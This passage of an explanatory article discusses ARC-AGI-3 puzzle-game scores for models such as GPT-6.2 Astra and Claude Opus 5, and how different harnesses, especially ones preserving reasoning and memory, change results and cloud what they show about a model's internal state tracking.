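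These aids make agents more reliable, and in practice it hardly matters where the correct state comes from, but they make it harder to tell what the model itself can track. An agent that finishes a 500-step task may have tracked the state throughout, or it may never have had to track it for more than five steps. Researchers could separate these cases in blindfold chess by hiding the board, but most tests of agents don't hide the observations.

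### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so a player has to find out what each control does and how to win. Models could hardly play them in the first half of 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent.

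OpenAI's model reached that score with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra also scored lower on the standard setup, at 62.7 percent compared with 99.9 percent with the adapter.

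Both setups are harnesses, the software around a model. A harness determines which tools the model can use and what it retains between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. These two harnesses differ in memory. The standard one carries forward notes that the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

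These descriptions give no indication that the adapter gave the model the rules or calculated the next state for it. The model did that work itself in both setups, but it kept more of the results with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a lower cost with the adapter ($19,000, compared with $26,000 without it), perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

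The effect was even larger for an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which at the time discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model's reasoning was kept and old context was compacted. With both changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

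Like OpenAI's models, Claude Opus 5 scores higher with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95 percent with its own harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. That harness may do more than preserve memory, so this result is harder to interpret than the comparison between ARC Prize's two setups.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the current state in its own shorthand, which began "L8: hub q2" and recorded the level, the direction in which a central hub pointed and the lengths of several mechanisms. It also wrote down the transition rules, meaning which controls do what. Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, finds this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

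So an autoregressive model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, write them down along with the current state, and use both to finish it. The score is much weaker evidence of how well the model tracks a state internally, because the player sees a new picture after each action, which shows much of the state. Even the standard harness lets the model keep notes, so 70.3 percent isn't a score for a model without memory. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the adapter preserves as opaque, which makes it hard to know whether the extra 30 points came from a better record of the current position, from rules the model would otherwise have forgotten, or from a list of things it had already tried. Hiding the picture for 20 actions at a time would help to separate these explanations, because the model would then have to work out the position from its own moves.
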